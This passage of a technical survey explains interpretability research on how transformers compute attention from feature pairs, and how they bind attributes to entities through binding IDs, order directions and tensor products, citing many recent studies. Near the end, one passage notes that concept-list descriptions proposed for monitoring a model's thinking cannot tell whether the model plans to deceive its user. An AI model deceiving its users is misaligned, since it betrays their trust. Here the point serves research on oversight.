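For the games latent, this adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helps. Among latents active on two-digit addition, most of the raw connections made sense, which let the researchers see the general pattern behind 36 + 59. But the adjustment fails for combinations that involve suppression. If one latent reliably keeps another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted connection is zero even if the model depends heavily on that suppression.

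## How attention combines features from different positions

The attribution graphs in the previous section freeze attention, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. Where the model attends often depends on a match between features at two positions, and neither position's list of active latents includes that match.

### Where to look and what to copy

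An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits each head into two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines how much the current position takes from itself and from each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) part determines what information is copied from those positions.

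In the QK part, the head multiplies the activation x at the current position by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query. It multiplies the activation y at each position it could attend to by another matrix, W_K, which gives a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the square root of their length d:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d

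The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving shares that add up to 1. The OV part multiplies each y by two more matrices, and the head adds up the results, weighted by these shares.

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x as long as y stays fixed, and linear in y as long as x stays fixed. If both activations are sums of latents, one can therefore multiply out the brackets. Let fᵢ be the strength of latent i at the current position and gⱼ the strength of latent j at the other one. The score is then a sum of terms

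fᵢ gⱼ × (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √d

with one term for every pair of latents, plus some terms that involve the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error. The last factor depends only on the model's weights and the latents' directions. It gives the amount that the pair adds to the score when both latents have strength 1.

### A match that neither position contains

Suppose a head should attend from a colour word to a fruit when the two go together. Its scores might look like this:

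| | banana | cherry |
|---|---|---|
| **yellow** | +1 | −1 |
| **red** | −1 | +1 |

Adding a colour score to a fruit score cannot produce this table. The two matching pairs would have to total 2 and the two mismatched pairs −2, but both totals are sums of the same four numbers, one each for yellow, red, banana and cherry, so they would have to be equal. Each colour averages 0 over the fruits and each fruit averages 0 over the colours, so the interaction, as defined earlier, accounts for the whole table. It equals 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

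An attention head can produce the table with a single dimension. The query is +1 for yellow and −1 for red, the key is +1 for banana and −1 for cherry, and the score is their product. The score is therefore +1 for yellow with banana and red with cherry, and −1 for the other two pairs. Olah's neuron for black circles and white triangles can't compute the equivalent table because a neuron adds its inputs before the nonlinear step instead of multiplying them.

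The attention score only multiplies features at one position with features at another. For a fixed query, the score is a weighted sum of the features at the other position, so it can't include an extra amount for "yellow" and "banana" both being present there. An earlier layer has to compute that conjunction first.

Attention heads also have trouble with combinations of three tokens. In a one-layer model, a head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep in mind". If the same head also handles "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This is because the QK part relates "keep" only to "in" or "at", and the OV part relates "keep" only to "mind" or "bay", so nothing in the head relates "in" to "mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in the one-layer models they studied.

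### What frozen attention left out

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that leaving out the QK part of attention made attribution graphs useless for many prompts. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph has a strong connection from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. This shows that the model copied the letter, but not how it chose "B" over "A" and "C", which is the interesting part.

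Their method has two parts. QK attributions are the expansion above, applied to one head and two positions. They compute every term and list the pairs by size. The second part identifies which heads are worth examining. For a connection from a source latent s to a target latent t in the next layer, they calculate a "head loading" for each head:

(strength of s) × (strength of t) × (effect of s on t through the head's OV part) × (attention from t's position to s's)

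A head can attend strongly to a position and still have a loading near zero if its OV circuit doesn't map the direction of s to the direction of t.

Head loadings are hard to compute with the transcoders of the previous section, because two latents can be many layers apart and the influence between them can pass through a chain of heads. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and only connected latents in adjacent layers, so that no path between connected latents passes through more than one head. But these connections run through the original MLPs again, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

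### Aunt Sally and multiple choice

In one test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, someone mentions visiting "Aunt Sally", and the text later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Researchers call this induction, which means repeating what followed the same word earlier. The attention heads that carried "Sally" forward had high attention scores from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" for two reasons. They tended to attend to names in general, and they matched the second "Aunt" with a latent for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally".

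That latent was active at "Sally" because other heads had already copied information from the first "Aunt" to the word after it. Those heads matched first names with titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt".

Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents at "Sally" only in the QK part of the relevant heads. The model then suggested generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate for the missing attention, because fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention of the rest.

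The multiple-choice prompt asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The important heads attended to "correct answer" latents at that option. Part of the attention score came from the query's constant offset, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. Another part came from latents indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" latents at B and adding them at A or C changed the model's choice. It remained unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid most of the inputs from the question.

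### Is a banana yellow?

The clearest example of a match is a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when the colour in the prompt is yellow and "No" when it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

They traced back from "Yes" to a latent for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to one for discordant statements. Each latent was active on only one of the two prompts, but both received input from largely the same latents at the word "banana", many of them for nouns in general. The inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

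On the yellow prompt, the connection ran through a group of heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and on the red prompt it ran through another group, the discordance heads. This difference was explained by the QK attributions, in which the query came from the colour word and the key from "banana". Pairs of yellow and banana latents raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while pairs of red and banana latents did the reverse. The OV parts of the two groups then turned similar information about the banana into different outputs.

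To test this, they changed only the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, adding one "red" latent and suppressing one "yellow" latent. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In further tests, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

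Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each respond to a different aspect of a statement, and that all of them have to indicate a match before the model answers "Yes". A single clear mismatch would be enough for a "No", much as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

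The steering test changes the colour but not the fruit, so its result could also come from a head that scores yellow above red for any fruit. The attributions are evidence against this explanation, because they assign the effect to pairs of colour and banana latents. A general bias towards yellow should appear mostly in pairs with the key's offset or with general noun latents. Also asking about red and yellow cherries would settle the question, because the signs should reverse, as in the table, if the head responds to the combination of colour and fruit.

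Sums provide better evidence for a general matching mechanism. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23, and the same heads distinguish the two. At "23", the query contained a latent for numbers five apart. This latent raised the concordance heads' score when paired with "5" and lowered it when paired with "6". Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. The weights are also consistent with matching. The combined QK matrices of the concordance heads have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that similar activations produce higher scores, while those of the discordance heads have mostly negative ones.

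*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes similar "consistency heads" in four open models with 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a calculation's result agree, or disagree, with the final answer. The models tended to miss errors when the same wrong number appeared in both places. Patching a small group of consistency heads made the models significantly better at detecting such errors, which suggests they had relied on agreement rather than on redoing the calculation.

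### Finding matches without a dictionary

QK attributions depend on an SAE, which may have split or merged the relevant features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the queries and keys directly instead.

The contrastive covariance method starts from a property that a query and a key can share. For each query, it compares keys that match the query in this property with keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Multiplying every number in the query by every number in the key gives a table of products for each pair. The contrastive covariance is the difference between the average table for matching pairs and the average table for mismatched pairs.

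In the fruit example, suppose the query is u for yellow and −u for red, and the key is v for banana and −v for cherry. The table of products is then uvᵀ for every matching pair and −uvᵀ for every mismatched pair. The difference is 2uvᵀ, which reveals both u and v. Anything else in the queries and keys cancels out if it is equally common in both groups. A property that needs several dimensions produces a sum of such terms, and the number of terms is its rank.

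Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task with two known properties. The method found the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When the head had too few, the properties overlapped and the estimates were wrong.

They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1, which gave five dimensions, one for each category. They took an item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped their keys' coordinates in these dimensions. This moved much more attention between the items than a swap in five random dimensions, but not all of it, so the heads must also use something that these categories don't capture. For entity binding, the subject of the next section, Lee and colleagues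 found ranks of up to ten, and part of the score again remained unexplained.

The main limitation is that a researcher has to know which property to look for. Even a correct result may not match the units the model uses. In the artificial task, the researchers counted a property with several independent components as a single property, but the trained heads treated each component separately.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a method that doesn't require choosing a property. Any head's QK matrix can be split into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, so that the score is a sum of at most d products. In a toy model, a few of these products made up most of the score only when a relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the scores of heads involved in a name-completion task generally became concentrated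 in fewer products during training. We would expect this if training aligns the directions with features, although someone still has to work out what each direction means.

### Attention rules and competition

An explanation of a single attention score applies to only one prompt. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn pairs of latents into general rules. They trained SAEs on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and used latents in the head's input to describe when each output latent fires.

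The simplest rules have the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the latent fires". One latent in the first layer fires mostly on "then" after an earlier "If". About 100 such rules approximated most output latents well, though latents in later layers needed more rules and the fit was worse. The test was fairly easy, however, because the rules had to distinguish the texts on which a latent fired most strongly from texts on which it didn't fire at all.

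Other rules require a token to be absent. A latent that fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, is suppressed if "twitter" appears in the text. This happens because positions compete for attention in the softmax. Suppose "://" has a score of 2 and all the other tokens together have as much weight, so "://" gets half of the attention. If "twitter" joins them with a score of 3, the share of "://" falls to 21%, although its own score hasn't changed. The lost attention goes to "twitter", which pushes the output latent down.

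Among texts that contained the right pair of latents, between 5% and 25% also contained such a distractor. When Friedman and colleagues put the distractor in front of texts that activated a latent, the latent weakened, and each additional copy weakened it further. Someone who only read texts that activate the latent would probably miss this, since the distractor is rare in them. The researchers also found a latent in the first layer whose strength grows with the number of times "games" appears, so some latents depend on how often a word occurs, not just whether it occurs.

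QK attributions don't capture this competition, because they explain each score separately. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the other positions' scores, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

Liu and Deng simulate the competition between keys using only the model's weights. They calculate the score between every two latents in a dictionary and apply the softmax across all possible keys. They call a latent a "query specialist" if some head would give over 95% of its attention to ten key latents. Deleting query specialists on real prompts changed the attention from their positions by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting comparable latents, depending on the model and layer. For "key hubs", which are latents that attract a lot of attention from at least ten others, the ratio was 9 to 37. These effects are large, but the simulation treats each position as if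 it contained only one latent, whereas in real text each attention score is a sum over many latents.

### One head on many kinds of text

Labels such as "concordance head" describe what an attention head does on the prompts researchers chose to study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining a head of Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text, and reports that narrow prompts often give a misleading picture of what a head does.

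One early head was known to measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours appeared as separate clusters in both the queries and the keys. Among years, the head attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, which the QK attributions hadn't revealed.

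The head that selected multiple-choice answers, by contrast, seemed to have a more general role. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seemed to match any content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce that content. For example, it matched the mood of a text with a request to classify it. The latents differed completely from one kind of text to another, and their directions in the residual stream were nearly perpendicular, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour. If they are right, a list of latent pairs would present one general rule as many seemingly unrelated ones.

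A third head provides the test that the banana case lacked. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

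They also compared queries for countries with keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and key. The subtraction removes any general preference for a particular country or city, leaving only the interaction. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

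On ordinary text, this head was much harder to follow. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had copied Zambian latents to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. The attention pattern alone would have shown that a country name attended to an article, but not that the article carried Zambian latents.

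### Features spread across heads

The examples so far treat the head as the natural unit, but a model could divide one attention behaviour among several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used a kind of transcoder for attention layers to test whether behaviours are spread over several heads. Each latent reads from one position and writes its direction at another, through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every latent to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error, and the latents became harder to interpret. Behaviours may also extend over several layers. A dictionary trained jointly on two attention layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate dictionaries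 with a similar error.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M with thousands of small units, each of which writes in only one direction. For each unit, they counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of its output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.

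Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. This is compatible with the two dictionary studies, which show that sparse descriptions work better when their units can draw on several heads. Such a unit can result from the dictionary's training objective rather than from how the model works, as with "blue square", and several heads may also do the same thing redundantly. A confirmed example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any individual head but becomes clear when the heads are examined together.

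Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, provide some evidence for redundancy. They continued training two models with a penalty on the number of attention connections between tokens, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original level. Afterward, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%, while their losses rose by only about 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. Explaining 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks then required up to four times fewer heads. Much of the spread across connections and heads in ordinary models is therefore unnecessary for predicting text, although the retrained models may do the tasks differently from the originals.

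### Position, many pairs and errors

Many current models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. How much a pair of latents contributes to the attention score then depends on the distance between them, and the score includes positional information that isn't in the residual stream. If a story mentions two aunts, the model should presumably repeat the name of the one mentioned more recently, and a list of latent pairs that ignores distance can't explain how it picks that name. Kamath and colleagues leave this for future work.

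The number of pairs is also a problem. With 100 active latents at each position, an attention score is the sum of 10,000 terms, and often no single term determines it. If the aunt in the example is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", at least two independent matches contribute to the score. A latent for "Mary" matches a latent for the token after "Mary", and a latent for the names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The cross terms between these two matches are weak.

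Some heads may need many such matches at once. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't closely rebuild attention patterns from a reasonably small number of active pairs of one query direction and one key direction, and about a thousand pairs for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. In work by He and colleagues, replacement layers also got much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. These results are compatible with the rank of 1 that Lee and colleagues found for fruits or animals. One category may need only one dimension, while a head that matches any name with an earlier mention of the same name needs enough dimensions to tell the names apart.

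Reconstruction errors matter more in an attention score than in a linear calculation because both the query and the key contain them. If the latents capture 80% of the relevant part of each, pairs of latents account for only 64% of the score. The other 36% comes from terms that include an error and have no interpretation.

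## How models record which attribute belongs to which thing

In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, the sum of "duck" and "capybara" doesn't show which animal sits on the other, because it is the same either way. Multiplying the two latents, as in the polynomial decoder of Koromilas and colleagues, doesn't help, because the product is also the same in both cases.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this problem into a general challenge to neural networks, arguing that they are inherently limited in expressing relations that have a direction. The classic reply is tensor products, a method Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the many other replies into three groups, which would have different effects on a learned dictionary.

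### Matrices, products and identifiers

The simplest fix is to transform one of the vectors before adding it. If x describes the animal on top and y the one underneath, the model can store

x + Ay

where A is a fixed matrix. The duck on the capybara is then duck + A·capybara, and the reverse is capybara + A·duck. If A is a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, the transformed directions are nearly perpendicular to the original ones, so later layers can read the two animals separately. Attention does something similar when a head adds information from another position through its OV part.

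An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn a latent for each of the m original directions and each of the m transformed ones, such as one for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echoes". Echo latents make a dictionary longer and could mislead anyone who uses it to steer a model. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each position. A probe for toxic content, trained only on a harmless last word, would find the transformed direction, A·toxic. Subtracting this direction everywhere would leave the original "toxic" direction in place, and that direction could matter more for the next word.

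Smolensky's method multiplies the vectors instead. The outer product xyᵀ is a table that contains every number in x times every number in y. One vector stands for a thing (the "filler") and the other for its role, and the tables for all the pairs add up:

T = f_duck r_topᵀ + f_capybara r_bottomᵀ

If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying T by r_top gives f_duck, which shows that the duck is on top. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers have a million products, so a model would have to compress the table to fit it into an activation. Much of the research on vector symbolic architectures, a family of schemes for storing structures in vectors, is about how to compress such tables.

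If any of m features can combine with any other, outer products produce up to m² directions, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur independently on one token in 10,000, they occur together on one in 100 million. The combination would then appear about 80 times in the 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries.

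The problem is smaller when there are a few fixed roles. For each role, the compressed product depends linearly on the filler, so it equals the filler's vector multiplied by a matrix for that role. Tensor products then reduce to the matrix method, and an SAE would need at most one latent for each pair of filler and role.

A model could also leave both descriptions as they are and mark them as belonging together, as a database links two records through a shared ID. If t₁ and t₂ are the activations at two positions, the model treats them as bound when

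A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

where A_id is a matrix that picks out the part of the activation containing the ID. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these IDs could be effectively random in every text, as long as different IDs are far apart. A latent would then have nothing consistent to detect.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the idea that language models use such identifiers. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They then copied activations between texts to find out what connects Alice to France.

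One text puts Alice in France and Bob in another country, and a second puts Carol in Peru and Dan in Japan. Copying the activation at "Peru" over the one at "France" made the model answer as if Alice lived in Peru's capital, and its answer about Bob didn't change. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. It suggests that the activation contains the country and a mark for "first pair", which is the same in both texts. If it contained a reference to Carol instead, the copying would have left Alice without a country.

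The model doesn't find the answer by token position, a property called position independence. To test whether the mark was just the token's position, the researchers changed the position information that attention uses, gradually shifting the two names until they had swapped places. The answers barely changed. Doing the same to the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whose it was.

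Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a binding ID to each activation. For the k-th pair of name and country, the activation at the name is f(name) + b(k), and the activation at the country is a similar sum with different vectors. They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the IDs. The table shows the share of answers that still matched the original text.

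| Intervention | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, using random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Making either swap alone reverses the answers, and making both restores them. For the question about Alice, the interaction is 0.97 − 0.00 − 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96, out of a possible 2. The IDs add linearly to the activations, but their effect on the answer depends almost entirely on whether they match. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent something only in a combination.

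The IDs also work outside the task they come from. On the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, IDs from a task about fruits gave 80% and IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. IDs estimated on the capitals task gave 88%, and random vectors gave 31%. Mixtures of IDs usually worked as IDs too, but the model confused two pairs whose IDs were close together. An attention head could compare IDs by closeness through its bilinear score.

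Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, and the interventions worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism. Estimating the IDs by averaging assumes they are roughly linear. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses similar estimates to study what happens when two boxes swap contents, and cautions that they may understate the mechanism if binding is nonlinear or changes from layer to layer.

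### The IDs encode order

If the second pair got a different random ID in each text, the IDs would cancel out when averaged over 500 samples. The IDs must therefore have something in common across texts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that this common factor is the order in which things appear.

Dai and colleagues used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ending with a question about what one box contained. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activation at the box's name in this question varied along one main direction according to the box's place in the list. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". After two steps it answered "map", the third object. Further steps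 led to later objects, although the model sometimes repeated or skipped one.

This is compatible with position independence, because order isn't the same as token position. Adding filler words at the start of the text moves every box to a later position but leaves the order unchanged. The amount of filler barely correlated with the activation's value along the order direction.

An SAE could therefore have a latent for "second item", contrary to the worry that IDs give it nothing to detect. But that latent wouldn't represent a relation. Dai and colleagues also tested texts that mention an apple and a box without putting one in the other, and the apple and box still had similar values along the order direction. The direction seems to encode order whether or not the things belong together. They only examined activations in the question, so their results don't show how the model assigns the order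 while reading the text.

### Position, content and pointers

Using order to match attributes to things works well for two or three pairs, but models also have to handle longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They ran all nine models on two of the ten tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

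Their method uses pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms give different answers. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what that activation contains.

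| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It first has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

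A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt to make its answer "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. Copying the activation no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation were a pointer, since the first prompt contained no "cod". Copying one layer later did produce "cod", so the model was able to output a word that wasn't in the prompt.

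In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups in a list of 20. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and most answers that no mechanism predicted were near the right position. Earlier studies may have found so little of the other mechanisms because they used only two pairs, so every pair was either first or last. When the positional signal was weak, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer came at the end of its group, and on the reflexive mechanism if it came at the beginning.

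Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted Gemma's answers by adding together a blurred bump around the position and a sharp spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored 0.95 on average. A model with only the positional mechanism scored 0.44, worse than a uniform guess (0.50), but this was a weak baseline because it put all the probability on one position. A blurred positional mechanism alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. Adding the other two mechanisms therefore improves the predictions, but by less than the 0.44 score suggests.

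The contributions also partly depend on each other. The lexical spike grew when it was close to the positional bump and shrank when it was close to the reflexive spike. When thousands of filler tokens separated the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for early groups. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

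Lee and colleagues found that separate parts of the query-key space encode an item's order and its identity, which fits the positional and lexical mechanisms.

### How training affects binding

The mechanism a model learns seems to depend on its training data. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of intervention to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text mostly used position, while a model also trained on images mostly matched content, even when tested on text. Matching content should work better on lists longer than those seen in training, because it doesn't involve counting.

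In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the networks couldn't memorise the answers. To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb swapped the estimated IDs and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute. It always changed when the vocabulary was large. It changed only 23% of the time when the vocabulary had five tokens, and only 44% of the time when every token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training.

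An MLP without attention also reached 100%, so binding IDs don't require the architecture of a language model. However, each sequence had only two pairs in fixed positions, so an ID that separates the first pair from the second is enough to solve the task. How the MLP uses the IDs is still unknown.

### Tensor products and echoes in real models

When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote their survey, the evidence for tensor products was mixed. A study of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, had found little sign of them, while there were some indications of them in recurrent networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, have since looked for them in seven language models. They fit the equation

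W(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b

to a model's activations, where W and b compress the table into a vector. They then replace the model's own activation with the result of the equation and check whether its behaviour changes. It changed little, if at all.

They also used the equation to edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

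A model with an unrelated direction for every word in every role would allow the same edit. McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely because such a model would need a huge number of directions. As more direct evidence, they fit the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject and found that it still worked on sentences in which it was. If "scientist as subject" had an unrelated direction, the other sentences would contain no information about that direction.

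Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, connect this to sparse dictionaries. They studied the activation at the final full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Fitted tensor products explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three models that produce sentence embeddings. They then used the fitted equation to build SAEs with one latent for each word in each role, without the usual training. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance in the activations on average.

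Each occupation then has two latents, one for when it is the subject and one for when it is the object. These are echoes in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense. It would be more interesting if an ordinary SAE learned them on its own. Zhang and McCoy also trained ordinary SAEs and measured how reliably a latent is more active on sentences with a given word in a given role than on other sentences. The scores for the three language models were 94% to 98%. But a latent that fires on "actor" in either role would score about 99% on "actor as subject", because few of the other sentences mention an actor. So we can't tell from these scores whether the SAEs learned echoes.

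Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a better test, which is to look for many pairs of seemingly redundant latents where the same linear map relates the two latents in each pair. *Slot Machines* (2026) seems to be the closest attempt so far, though it uses probes instead of latents. In texts that describe several people in turn, a single token contained traits of more than one person. The probes used one set of directions for the current person's traits and another for the previous person's. The two sets were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), as one would expect of echoes.

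A pure rotation would also preserve the similarities between traits. If "kind" and "generous" have similar directions for the current person, a rotation would make them equally similar for the previous one. These similarities were only weakly correlated between the two sets of directions (r = 0.34), so the second set isn't a rotated copy of the first. The two sets could still be related by another linear map, such as that of a real attention head, which usually distorts the activation and discards part of it.

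Linear methods may also miss some bindings. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) examined the token that DINOv2-Large, a vision model, uses to summarise an image. Probes that could multiply pairs of numbers in the activation recovered almost as much information as a neural network with 3 million parameters about which features belonged to the same object. The paper concludes that most of this information is quadratic. An SAE's encoder would have trouble detecting it, because the encoder only takes weighted sums before applying its threshold. The result may not hold for language models.

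### What a list of latents would leave out

For the prompt "Ann has the key, Bob has the map", a list of the latents active anywhere in the text might include "Ann", "Bob", "key" and "map". The list would be the same if Ann had the map and Bob had the key.

Listing the latents separately for each position helps if the dictionary has latents for order. A "first" latent would then be active at "Ann" and "key", and a "second" latent at "Bob" and "map". But a reader would also need to know that the model pairs things with the same order, and this rule is in the attention weights, not in any latent.

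A single latent could record the binding if the model copies information about Ann to the word "key". The latent would have to be specific to Ann as the owner, and its label would have to mention that role. If an automatic description were just "Ann", it would again leave out the binding.

The activation at "Ann" can't contain the key, because the key comes later in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that this activation can still serve as an address that a later activation links to the key. So failing to find the key at "Ann" with a probe doesn't show that the position is irrelevant to the binding.

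Some of the marks models use have a clear meaning. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Both colours were still readable at a later mention of the cup. A direction that distinguished reality from the painting at "cup" also worked at "bowl", with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00, so it isn't specific to one object. A latent for "in the painting" would capture this mark, but not which colour goes with it.

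In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of concepts leaves out. They used a method that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction and describes an activation by its most active words. Researchers have proposed using such descriptions to monitor what a model is thinking. But the same concepts are involved whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model, and only the first would be alarming.

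The test sentences were about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who did what independently of word order. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy at predicting who did what from the activation at the end of the sentence. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy across three models |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.98–0.99 |
| The part that the 16 most active words describe | 0.57–0.59 |
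| A random part with the same number of dimensions | 0.59–0.64 |

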